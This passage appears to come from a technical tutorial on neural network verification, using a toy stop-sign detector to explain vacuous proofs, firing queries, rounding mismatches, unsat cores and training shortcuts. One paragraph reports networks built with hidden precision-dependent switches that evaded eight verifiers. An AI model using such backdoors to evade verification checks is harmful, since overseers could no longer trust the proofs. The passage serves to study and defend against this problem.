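- **If x1 ≥ x2**, then n2 = x1 − x2. Where n1 is zero, g = x2 − x1, which is at most 0. Where n1 is positive, x1 cancels and g = 2·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.2.

The maximum of g on the region is therefore 0. Since this is below 0.3, the detector never fires.

The order of the splits affects the amount of work. The case x1 ≥ x2 needed a further split on n1. A verifier that starts with n1 needs only one split, because n2 is always active in this region when n1 is.

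In a large network, poor choices of split can make the number of cases grow exponentially. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, used earlier queries on the same networks to train a program that chooses the splits in the verifier Marabou. The program reduced average verification time by 6% to 56% compared with Marabou's built-in rules. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, instead simulated several candidate splits before choosing one, and solved up to 57% more problems. A firing query that times out is therefore worth retrying with another splitting rule.

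Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 0.4, the range of x1 + x2 − 1, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. That line gives an upper limit on n1 that depends on x1 and x2:

```
n1 ≤ (2/7)·(x1 + x2)
n2 ≥ (2/7)·(x1 − x2)      because n2 ≥ 0 and n2 ≥ x1 − x2
g = n1 − n2 ≤ (4/7)·x2 ≤ (4/7)·0.4 ≈ 0.229
```

This is looser than the true maximum of 0, but it is below 0.3 and so proves that the detector never fires.

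A verifier that returns "unknown" may still have narrowed down M, the largest value of g on the region. Any input found so far gives a lower limit on M, and any sound bound gives an upper limit. In the example, the gradient climbs reached 0 and the interval bounds gave 0.4. The threshold lies between these limits, so they don't settle the query. The linear bound lowers the upper limit to 0.229, which is below the threshold, so no input in the region fires the detector. When branch and bound runs out of time, it has usually ruled out some parts of the region. Any firing input must lie in the parts that remain, so new gradient climbs should start there.

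An engineer who trims the region or raises the threshold often has to query the same detector again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses contradictions found in one query to speed up later queries on the same network. Either change only adds constraints, so a combination of neuron states that was impossible before remains impossible.

### Why the same approximation can help one query and mislead the other

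Verifiers often replace a network with an over-approximation, which allows more behaviour than the real network. The main proof remains sound because the approximated detector may fire on extra inputs but still fires on every input where the real one does. A proof that the controller complies on the larger set therefore covers the real firing set.

The firing query needs more care because SAT is now the reassuring answer. As with the softmax approximation, an over-approximated detector may fire on inputs where the real one does not, so a SAT result can make a vacuous pass look meaningful. An UNSAT result is still reliable.

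| Approximated detector | Main proof | Firing query |
|---|---|---|
| may fire on extra inputs | "proved" is reliable, a counterexample may be false | UNSAT is reliable, a firing input may be false |
| may miss some firing inputs | "proved" may be false, any counterexample makes the real detector fire | UNSAT may be false, a firing input is reliable |

On the region with b = 0.4, the careless controller never brakes, so the main proof of the rule "if a sign is detected, do not brake" succeeds with any detector, including an over-approximated one. If the engineer also uses interval bounds for the firing query, n1 and n2 can take any values in their ranges independently. The query then has the solution n1 = 0.4 and n2 = 0, which no object in the region produces. The engineer has a proof and an apparent firing input, but the pass is still vacuous.

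A complete verifier avoids this by checking a candidate against the exact ReLU functions before it answers SAT. The risk arises when someone has simplified the detector beforehand or takes "unknown" to mean that the detector can fire. A firing query needs both SAT and UNSAT answers to be correct, and some authors define soundness to cover both. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples.

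*PREMAP* (2024) computes an under-approximation of the inputs in a region that meet a condition on a network's output, so every input in the computed set is guaranteed to meet the condition. It repeatedly splits the region and adjusts its bounds to enlarge this set. If the condition is g ≥ τ and the set is non-empty, the detector can fire. An empty set does not prove that the detector can't fire, because the method may have missed the firing inputs.

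### Re-running the input on the deployed detector

A firing input should make the detector fire in the car, and the arithmetic there may differ from the verifier's. The point (0.65, 0.65) is the smallest object on which the example detector fires, and in exact arithmetic g there is exactly 0.3. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately:

| Arithmetic | Computed g | Stored threshold | Fires? |
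|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
| 64-bit | 0.30000000000000004 | 0.29999999999999999 | yes |
| 32-bit | 0.29999995 | 0.30000001 | no |

A verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic would report a firing input that a 32-bit detector in the car ignores.

Verifiers that allow for their own rounding errors don't solve this, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World*. These verifiers bound the real-valued network, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and its result depends on the order of the additions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

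Szász and colleagues used sums like this to hide switches in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.11% in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. In one version, processing ten images together on a graphics card instead of one flipped the behaviour. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every one missed both the switch that depended on numerical precision and the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition.

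These networks were built to deceive. Ordinary rounding differences are usually tiny, but they matter for inputs close to the threshold, which solvers often return because such inputs only just satisfy the constraints. Cordeiro and colleagues report that verifiers using real-valued arithmetic found some counterexamples to competition benchmarks that are not counterexamples for the floating-point network. They also cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms when the comparison includes the camera and image processing.

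The engineer should therefore run every firing input through the deployed detector, with the same hardware, numerical precision, batch size and image processing as in the car. If the camera stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, the engineer should first round the input to those steps and check that it is still in X. It also helps to require a margin in the verifier's query. Using g ≥ 0.35 instead of g ≥ 0.3 excludes (0.65, 0.65) but still allows (0.7, 0.7), where g is 0.4. If no input has that margin, the engineer can search again with the original threshold and test any input found on the deployed detector.

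A search that uses labelled examples, random samples or gradient ascent avoids the problem if it runs the deployed implementation from the start. Szász and colleagues make the same point about searches for adversarial examples.

An UNSAT answer is harder to check than a SAT answer. Anyone can check a SAT answer by evaluating the network, but a proof of UNSAT may grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), researchers had Marabou write proofs for 113 UNSAT results. Some of the proofs contained errors, probably from numerical instability, although the UNSAT results were correct.

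The gap between the proven bound and the threshold gives some idea of how much rounding matters. In the example, a bound of 0.229 is well below the threshold of 0.3, but a bound of 0.2999999 would not rule out that a 32-bit detector fires.

### Reading vacuity off an existing proof

A verifier that has proved the main property may already have shown that the detector never fires. The evidence is in the constraints that the proof uses. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) defines an *unsat core* as a subset of the constraints that is contradictory by itself. A core is *minimal* if dropping any of its constraints removes the contradiction.

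For a detector-guarded property, the constraints describe the region, the detector's neurons, the condition g ≥ τ, the controller's neurons and the forbidden output. If an unsatisfiable core contains only constraints on the region, the detector and its threshold, they all belong to the firing query, so the firing set is empty and the proof doesn't depend on the controller. If the core contains only constraints on the region, the controller and the forbidden output, the controller never produces that output in the region, whether or not the detector fires. A core containing only one network's neuron equations suggests that the encoding is faulty.

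For example, the linear proof for the region with b = 0.4 uses x2 ≤ 0.4, the formulas for n1 and n2, and g ≥ 0.3. It doesn't use f, so it shows that the pass is vacuous.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work with proofs built from the same kind of step. Their version of Marabou records a tree of case splits, with a list of weights at the end of each branch. Multiplying the linear constraints by these weights and adding them up gives an impossible statement, such as "0 is less than −2". The proof also contains lemmas, which are tighter limits on individual neurons that the verifier derived earlier.

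Looking at only the last step of the proof isn't enough, because that step may use lemmas derived from the controller. On the full unit square, the repaired controller f = 0.6 − x2 fails to brake only if x2 is below 0.6. Suppose the verifier stores this limit as a lemma. For x2 up to 0.6, g is at most 0.2, which contradicts g ≥ 0.3. The pass isn't vacuous, since the detector fires at (0.7, 0.7), for example, but it looks vacuous because the final step uses only the detector and the stored limit.

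Isac and colleagues trace such dependencies to save memory by discarding lemmas that no step needs. For each final contradiction, their algorithm finds the limits it uses and the lemmas that supplied them, then repeats this for those lemmas until it reaches the original constraints. A vacuity check would also need each constraint labelled with the network it belongs to. If the traces from every branch end only in constraints from the region, the detector and its threshold, the detector never fires in that region.

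A proof may also use the controller without needing it. Suppose a controller with f = 0.35 − x2 brakes for everything of size 0.35 or more. On the region with b = 0.4, the verifier may store the lemma that a violation requires x2 below 0.35. The linear proof then uses this lemma, and therefore the controller, to get g ≤ (4/7)·0.35 = 0.2. Without the lemma, x2 can go up to 0.4 and the bound rises to 0.229, which is still below 0.3, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

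A second algorithm by Isac and colleagues performs this kind of test. It calculates how far each contradiction could weaken before it disappears, and drops the lemmas that contribute least as long as the contradiction remains. Their best-performing method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and increased verification time by 7% to 20%. Most of the reduction came from tracing dependencies.

Even a minimal core can fail to reveal a vacuous pass, because the same constraints may have several minimal cores. One example is the rule "if a sign is detected, do not brake" with the careless controller, again on the region with b = 0.4. A violation requires f ≤ 0, and therefore x2 ≥ 0.8, which contradicts x2 ≤ 0.4. The constraints behind this contradiction form a minimal core that doesn't include the detector. The constraints for the region, the detector and its threshold contain another core. If the solver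 returns the first core instead of this one, the engineer won't learn that the detector never fires on the region.

A core can therefore prove that the firing set is empty, but it cannot prove that some input fires the detector. If the core includes the controller, the engineer still has to run the firing query.

Hardware engineers have used proofs in a similar way. When a formula passes, a SAT solver produces a resolution proof, which is a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction. Simmonds, Davies, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2007) analysed this proof and identified the parts of the formula not used in it as vacuous, which reduced the number of further model-checking runs.

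The method needs a verifier that writes proofs. Among the specialised neural network verifiers that Cordeiro and colleagues compared in 2025, only Marabou wrote them. With other verifiers, a separate query on g is simpler. Marabou's original proof-writing version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, but tracing dependencies and deleting unused lemmas during the run prevented this on all of them.

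Cores, where available, can save work when the controller changes. Li and Li collect cores while verifying a network, then check whether they still hold for the compressed network so that the verifier can skip cases it has already excluded. A core that contains only the region, the detector and its threshold doesn't need this check when only the controller changes.

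## Judging whether the firing inputs are real and how many there are

A firing input shows that the detector can fire in the region, but the firing query can return an input that doesn't contain a stop sign. If the detector fires only on inputs without stop signs, the property passes the vacuity check, but the proof gives no information about stop signs.

The running example can reproduce this. Suppose the sun has bleached every stop sign in some country, so that real signs have a redness x1 of at most 0.5 and a size x2 of at most 0.75. The detector's output on these signs is at most 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, so it never fires on them. Suppose also that the controller is f = 1.3 − x1 − x2, so the car brakes when redness and size add up to at least 1.3. The sum is at least 1.3 wherever the detector fires, so the verifier proves the property on the unit square.

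The firing query returns an input such as (0.7, 0.7), the compliance query returns (0, 0), and the firing set fills 18% of the square, so the pass is not formally vacuous. But the car still drives past every real stop sign, because the detector doesn't fire on any of them.

### Confident outputs on meaningless images

Image classifiers have long given confident answers to images that show nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took networks that performed well on photographs or handwritten digits and searched for images that each network would assign to a given class. They used gradient ascent and also evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a set of images and keep the ones that score best. The searches produced images that people could not recognise at all but that the networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, such as white noise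 classified as a lion.

More recent networks have the same weakness. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a generator against a classifier with fixed weights. The generator learns to produce images that the classifier confidently assigns to a given class, and extra terms in the training objective push the images to differ from one another. Suhail and Sethi show results for all ten classes of four data sets (digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs). The classifiers were almost perfectly confident, although the images looked nothing like the training data.

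Both groups searched for such images deliberately, so their results show that the images exist but not how often a camera would record one. For a firing query, only their existence matters, because a solver also searches for images and accepts any that meets the constraints. Suhail and Sethi's classifiers were small convolutional networks, but the networks that Xie and colleagues verified were even smaller. Raising the threshold is unlikely to help much, since 99.99% confidence would pass almost any threshold an engineer might choose.

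If the solver returns noise, the detector may still fire on real signs too. The noise is then a false alarm, which doesn't weaken a proof. The proof loses its value when the detector doesn't fire on real signs. We can check for this by running the detector on labelled photographs that lie in the region, but not by looking at one strange image.

### An autoencoder in the antecedent

An engineer can also add a condition to the antecedent that excludes meaningless images. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* compares verification with and without such a condition, using images of handwritten digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The property required the classifier's confidence to exceed a limit whenever it assigned an image to a given class. The added condition limited the property to images that an autoencoder reproduced with an error of at most ε in every pixel.

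Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked close to the data. With it, the two counterexamples they show resemble digits. This compares selected images by eye, so it doesn't establish how often meaningless images still pass with the autoencoder. The contrast is still large, as one would expect from the construction. The autoencoder compresses 196 pixel values into a hidden layer of 10 neurons, so its outputs lie on a surface with at most 10 dimensions. An image passes only if it lies within ε of that surface, and very little noise does.

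With any neural antecedent, there may be no input that satisfies it, and here that happens if the limit ε is too small. Xie and colleagues tried limits from 0.05 to 0.14, and every run of this property ended in a counterexample. Each counterexample satisfied the limit, so none of the limits was too small for the networks they tested. If a run had ended in a proof, they would have needed a separate query to check whether any input satisfied the limit.

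Suppose the engineer adds an autoencoder to the running example, and its training images contained no object larger than 0.5. It reproduces redness correctly but cuts size off at 0.5:

```
output of the autoencoder:   (x1, min(x2, 0.5))
reconstruction error:        max(0, x2 − 0.5)
```

The new property is "if g ≥ 0.3 and the reconstruction error is at most ε, brake". On the unit square, the detector fires only on objects of size 0.65 or more, where the error is at least 0.15. With ε = 0.1, no input meets both conditions, so the property holds for every controller. Each condition can be met separately, since (0.7, 0.7) makes the detector fire and (0.2, 0.2) has no error. With ε = 0.2, objects of size 0.65 to 0.7 can satisfy both, and the verifier finds that the careless controller, f = 0.8 − x2, doesn't brake for them.

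On the full pixel range, the reconstruction limit alone is often satisfiable. If the autoencoder's outputs always stay within the pixel range, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it reproduces at least one image exactly, though that image may be a featureless blur. When the antecedent is empty, the cause is usually the combination of the limit with a detector or a smaller region, so the firing query has to include both networks, as with any longer antecedent.

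Engineers can set ε the way they set the detector's threshold, from real images and before the proof. They run the autoencoder on photographs of stop signs that were left out of its training set and choose a limit that nearly all of them meet. In the example, testing a single photograph of a size 0.7 sign would have shown that ε = 0.1 was too tight.

### Estimating the firing rate from samples

Once the firing inputs look plausible, their number matters, because the proof covers very few inputs if the detector fires only in one odd corner of the region. The estimate that takes the least compute comes from running the detector on random samples. If it fires on 27 of 1,000 independent samples, the firing rate is about 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.7% to 3.7%.

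If it fires on none of them, the samples still give an upper limit, like the limit of 3% after 100 samples. For a firing rate of p, setting the chance that all n samples miss, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the general rule

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 samples without a firing, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

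Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use the general form of this rule. If n samples all have some property, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a share R of the whole region has it, provided that n ≥ ln δ / ln R. Taking "the detector does not fire" as the property gives these sample sizes:

| To show that the firing rate is below | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
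|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 samples | 688 samples |
| 0.5% | 598 samples | 1,379 samples |
| 0.01% | 29,956 samples | 69,075 samples |

The formula requires independent samples, but it doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of pixels. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive may show only a few hundred different scenes, and treating the frames as independent makes the limit look far tighter than it is.

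The limit also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Uniform samples from a region measure the firing set's share of the volume, which means very little for images. *PREMAP* gives an example in which increasing the permitted change to each pixel of a digit from 0.06 to 0.07 increases the region's volume by tens of orders of magnitude. For a 784-pixel image, the factor is (0.07/0.06)^784, or about 10^52. All the photographs of stop signs that anyone will ever take could fit into a share of the pixel range too small for sampling to detect. Samples of recorded road images measure how often the detector fires in traffic, which is much closer to what the engineer wants to know.

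### Guaranteed inner approximations

The firing set is the *preimage* of "g is at least τ", meaning the set of inputs that produce that output. Sampling gives estimates of its size with a margin of error. *PREMAP* computes an inner approximation of the set, which can prove that the detector fires and gives a guaranteed lower limit on the set's size.

The method starts with bound propagation. It computes a linear function of the input, rather than a single number, and this function never exceeds g in the region. The detector must fire on every input in the region where the function reaches τ. These inputs form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

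For the running example on the unit square, g = n1 − n2, with n1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and n2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Since ReLU never lowers a number, n1 is at least x1 + x2 − 1. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU curve gives n2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

```
g ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2  =  (x1 + 3·x2 − 3)/2
```

The right-hand side is at least 0.3 when x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 3.6. In the square, this is a triangle with corners at (0.6, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.867) and an area of about 0.027. This one linear bound therefore shows that the firing set is not empty and that it fills at least about 2.7% of the square. Any inner approximation with positive volume gives both results.

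Splitting the region along x1 = x2 improves the bound because the formula for n2 is exact on each side. Where x1 ≤ x2, the polytope is x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3, with area 0.1225. Where x1 ≥ x2, it is x2 ≥ 0.65, with area 0.06125. Together, the two polytopes make up the whole firing set, which covers 18.4% of the square.

On the region with sizes up to 0.7, the approximation before any split is empty even though the true firing set fills 2.7% of the region, because the same kind of bound never exceeds 0.112. *PREMAP* reports that this happens in practice in the first iterations, so its splitting rule also considers how far the sampled points are from the approximation.

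Marzari and colleagues tested several methods on the same computer. One task used VCAS, a set of small four-input networks that give aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice. Another was Dubinsrejoin, in which an eight-input network guides an aircraft back to its leader. Coverage is the share of the true preimage that the approximation contains.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
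|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact computation | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | *PREMAP* | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | *PREMAP* | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Marzari and colleagues' own method, RF-ProVe, gives up certainty for speed. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, trains many shallow decision trees on them, and collects the boxes in which every sample had the desired output. It then checks each box with fresh samples, using the formula above with R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, and discards the box if any sample fails. Without this check, the share of wrongly included inputs on Dubinsrejoin rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. The difference from *PREMAP* hardly matters for a vacuity check, because each accepted box contains sampled inputs on which the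 detector fired, which proves that firing inputs exist. Only *PREMAP*'s guarantee is sufficient for a statement about every input in the box.

Images are harder. *PREMAP* examined a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons when some pixels of an image could take any value. For a 3-by-3 pixel patch in the centre, it needed one polytope and under three seconds. For a 4-by-4 patch, it produced 678 polytopes in about eight minutes and covered 38% of the preimage, or 43% with a refined version. The coverage figures are estimates from samples, but the polytopes are guaranteed to lie inside the preimage.

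A successor, PREMAP2, also handles convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, report that it is at least ten times faster than the original on control tasks and finishes three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit. Their motivating examples are a traffic sign with graffiti on it and one partly hidden by a sunbeam. An engineer could apply the same method to a stop sign detector. The region would contain one photograph of a stop sign with every possible pattern in a small square, and the inner approximation would contain only patterns under which the detector certainly still fires.

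PREMAP2 also adds confidence intervals for the estimated volumes and supports non-uniform input distributions, so likely inputs can count for more. With a distribution that resembles real traffic, the result would be closer to the detector's firing rate on the road than to the share of pixel space where it fires. But someone has to supply that distribution, which for camera images is about as difficult as describing which images are real.

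### Bounds on the firing probability

Branch and bound can give lower and upper bounds on the firing rate. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the inputs into boxes and use bound propagation to find boxes where every input meets a given condition on the network's output and boxes where none does. The rest remain undecided. The total probability of the boxes where every input meets the condition is a lower bound on the condition's probability. One minus the total probability of the boxes where none does is an upper bound. The algorithm keeps splitting undecided boxes, which brings the two bounds closer together.

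On the unit square of the running example, with uniformly distributed inputs and exact bounds on each box, the numbers are easy to count:

| Boxes | Detector fires throughout | Never fires | Undecided | Firing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 6.3% to 31.3% |
| 64 | 7 | 49 | 8 | 10.9% to 23.4% |

The true value is 18.4%. Once the lower limit is above zero, the firing set can't be empty. If the upper limit reaches zero, the firing set has no volume, but it may still contain inputs, as it does at b = 0.65, where it is a line segment. An ordinary firing query is therefore better for proving that the set is empty.

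Boetius and colleagues tried the method on ACAS Xu networks, where the condition was the violation of a safety property. For a detector, the firing condition would replace the violation. For one network, the method put the violation rate between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to compute the rate, which was 1.43%. For another network, the exact rate was 0.15%, but the lower limit was still 0.00% after a minute and reached 0.08% after an hour. The lower limit for a rare condition can thus stay at zero for a while, so a zero from a short run is no evidence that the firing set is empty.

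The number of inputs is the main limit on this method. In a series of income-prediction problems, it solved those with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each but ran out of time after an hour on the one with eight. Making the network larger had little effect, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so the method is better suited to images that a generator draws from a few settings, such as a sign's distance. The engineer can then split those settings instead of the pixels.

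Probabilities also treat an empty firing set differently from logic. An engineer might ask how likely the car is to brake when the detector fires:

> P(brakes | fires) = P(fires and brakes) / P(fires).

If the detector never fires, the logical rule "if it fires, brake" is true, but this fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. Boetius and colleagues discuss a similar fraction, in which the condition restricts the shape of the input region. They advise first checking that the condition has a positive probability, which their own algorithm can do. So in probabilistic verification, someone who follows this advice finds the vacuous case before getting a result.

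### How many real signs the proof covers

None of these measurements uses information about which inputs are real signs. The controller at the beginning of this section would pass them all, although its firing set, which fills 18% of the square, contains no sign. Finding out how much of the intended rule a proof covers requires comparing the detector's decisions with human labels.

Cheng and colleagues set up this comparison for their detectors of road features, in a part of their paper about detectors that make mistakes. Applied to stop signs, it divides all frames that the camera records into four groups with these probabilities:

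| | Sign in view | No sign in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector fires** | α | β |
| **Detector does not fire** | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

If a verifier has proved "if the detector fires, brake" for all of these frames, the car brakes in every frame in the top row. The intended rule, "if a sign is in view, brake", does not apply in the bottom-right group because there is no sign. The car can therefore violate the intended rule only in the group whose probability is γ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof gives a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ.

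This is correct as a statement about frames, but it has the same weakness as the logical conditional, because every frame without a sign counts as a success. Suppose signs appear in 1% of frames and the detector never fires. Then α and β are zero, γ is 1%, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability, although the proof covers no signs. A car without brakes would get the same figure, since it can only break the rule in the 1% of frames that show a sign. If signs appeared in only 0.1% of frames, the same detector would give a guarantee of 99.9%.

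Cheng and colleagues' guarantee requires the controller to behave safely on all the training examples that the detector misses, which would catch the worst cases. If the detector never fires, it misses every sign in the training data, so someone has to run the controller on all of them, and a car that never brakes would fail. But passing shows only that the controller behaves safely on a finite set of images. The proof adds nothing to that result, and the 99% still comes from the frames without signs.

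The figure to report is the share of real signs on which the detector fires, known in machine learning as *recall*:

> recall = α / (α + γ).

Once the property is proved, the car brakes at every sign that makes the detector fire, so the detector's recall is a lower limit on how often the car brakes when a sign is in view. The following values assume that signs appear in 1% of frames.

| Detector | α | γ | 1 − γ | Recall |
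|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fires | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| fires only on noise or lorries | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| misses half the signs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 50% |
| misses one sign in ten | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% |

The four values of 1 − γ are within one percentage point of each other, while recall ranges from 0% to 90%. Recall also shows when a detector fires only on the wrong things, which the firing query can't do. The formula leaves out the false alarms, β, because they don't weaken the proof. They are still worth reporting, because α/(α + β) is the share of firing frames that show a real sign. If that share is low, most of the counterexamples a verifier finds will probably show lorries instead of signs.

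The proof covers a sign only if its image lies in the verified region X and the detector fires on it. If 90% of photographed signs lie in X and the detector fires on 80% of those, the proof covers 72% of the signs. This percentage should be calculated over all the signs the property was meant to cover, because otherwise the engineer could raise it by excluding difficult signs from X.

Recall is estimated from labelled photographs, so the number of photographs should be reported with it. If 30 independently chosen signs all lie in the region and make the detector fire, almost 10% of signs could still fall outside the proof, by the same 3/n rule as before. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 signs without a miss. These should be different signs on different roads, because many frames of one sign give little information about the others. In the country with the bleached signs, one roadside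 photograph would have been enough to raise the suspicion that the proof covers none of them.

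## Training networks on the property without silencing the detector

So far, we have assumed that both networks are fixed before verification begins, but engineers can also train them to satisfy the property. If training can change the detector, it may lower the detector's output until the detector no longer fires, and the property then holds vacuously.

### How the loss pushes the detector down

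Training needs a loss, a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the violation gets worse. Let p, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the detector fires on an input, and q the degree to which the controller complies. A common loss for "if the detector fires, the controller complies" is

> loss = p(1 − q).

Gradient descent changes p and q in proportion to the slope of the loss in each direction:

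```
slope in p:   1 − q
slope in q:   −p
```

At p = q = 0.1, the loss p(1 − q) has slope 0.9 in p and −0.1 in q. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 therefore lowers p by 0.09 and raises q by 0.01, so the detector's output falls nine times as fast as the controller improves. Some methods minimise −log(1 − p(1 − q)) instead, which multiplies both slopes by the same factor and leaves the ratio at nine.

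If p and q could change freely in tiny steps, p² − (1 − q)² would stay constant. The detector's p would therefore reach zero first if p + q started below 1, and the controller would reach full compliance first if p + q started above 1.

| Start (p, q) | Slope in p | Slope in q | Where descent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.1 | p = 0, q ≈ 0.11 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.7 | p = 0, q ≈ 0.43 |
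| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.6 | p ≈ 0.33, q = 1 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.9 | p ≈ 0.75, q = 1 |

In the second row, which is the dangerous case, the detector starts out recognising the sign fairly clearly and the car is about to drive past it, yet descent ends with a silent detector and a car that still doesn't brake properly. Once p is zero, the slope in q is zero too, so the rule no longer trains the controller. In a real network each weight affects many inputs, so these endpoints are only a guide.

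Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, studied this loss and several alternatives. They trained a digit classifier with 1% of its images labelled, adding rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". When they measured violation as p(1 − q), only 8% of the total gradient went to the consequents. The rest lowered antecedents, and 99% of that gradient was correct, because most pairs of images don't show two zeros. Accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.9%.

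Lowering the antecedent's truth value is usually the right correction because the antecedent is usually false. Most road images, for example, contain no stop sign. For a safety rule, the problem is the few cases where the antecedent was true and training lowered its value anyway.

### Which networks are exposed

The most exposed case is a detector and controller that train together on the property. Suppose the detector in the running example has a trainable offset c, which starts at 0:

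> g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − c.

Increasing c has the same effect as raising the threshold by c, except that the optimiser does it without anyone having to decide. With a controller that never brakes, training can satisfy the property on the unit square by raising c above 0.7, which empties the firing set. With the careless controller, f = 0.8 − x2, c = 0.3 is enough to satisfy the property. The detector then still fires on some inputs, so a vacuity check after training would miss this partial silencing.

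Training can also silence a detector in a less obvious way, through layers the detector shares with the controller. Suppose an engineer freezes the detector's last step, g = n1 − n2, but training can still change the neuron n1 that feeds it. If n1 changes from ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) to ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8), it never exceeds 0.2 on the unit square, so the detector never reaches 0.3. This can happen to any detector that takes input from the controller's late layers if training continues after the detector is fitted.

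If the detector is trained separately and all its layers are frozen, training on the property cannot silence it by changing its weights. The property can still pass vacuously if the detector never fires in the chosen region at the chosen threshold. In a closed loop, the controller may also learn to avoid the states where the detector fires.

### Satisfying a rule by making its antecedent false

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, call this outcome *shortcut satisfaction*. Their clearest experiment removes the labels of all handwritten sixes from the training data and instead supplies the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a nine, the original image is a six. Because the same network evaluates both parts of the rule, it can satisfy the rule either by learning to recognize sixes or by no longer classifying rotated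 sixes as nines.

Their method rewrites "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q" and assigns each half a cost, which measures how far it is from being true. An earlier method, DL2, multiplies the two costs, which gives the same kind of imbalance as p(1 − q). Li and colleagues use a weighted sum, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that training adjusts to make the sum as small as possible:

> cost = w · (cost of "not P") + (1 − w) · (cost of Q).

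With p and 1 − q as the two losses and w = 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, so the controller receives a full signal even when p is small. But minimising over w shifts weight towards the smaller loss. At p = q = 0.1 the antecedent has the smaller loss, so the weights alone would lead back to silencing the detector. In the digit experiment, the labelled nines probably prevent this. A rotated six looks like a nine, so training the detector to reject it conflicts with the ordinary classification loss, and learning the six gives a lower loss overall.

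A second component balances the rule's loss against the classification loss. It divides the rule's loss by a spread, re-estimated throughout training from the current values of that loss, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment with other methods, including their own, MatLP. These are the results for the sixes in the test set:

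| Experiment | Method | Rotated six not read as nine | Six read as six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no rule | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | DL2 | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | weighted sum | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue | no rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue | weighted sum | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue | DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue | MatLP | 77.7% | 92.3% |

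In the original experiment, the weighted sum learned the sixes almost perfectly, while all five rival methods scored 0.0% on them. When Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment, the weighted sum failed as completely as its rivals had. They trained on 10,000 samples for five epochs, which may have been too short for the weights to settle, but they don't investigate the difference. It is therefore uncertain whether the method works on this task.

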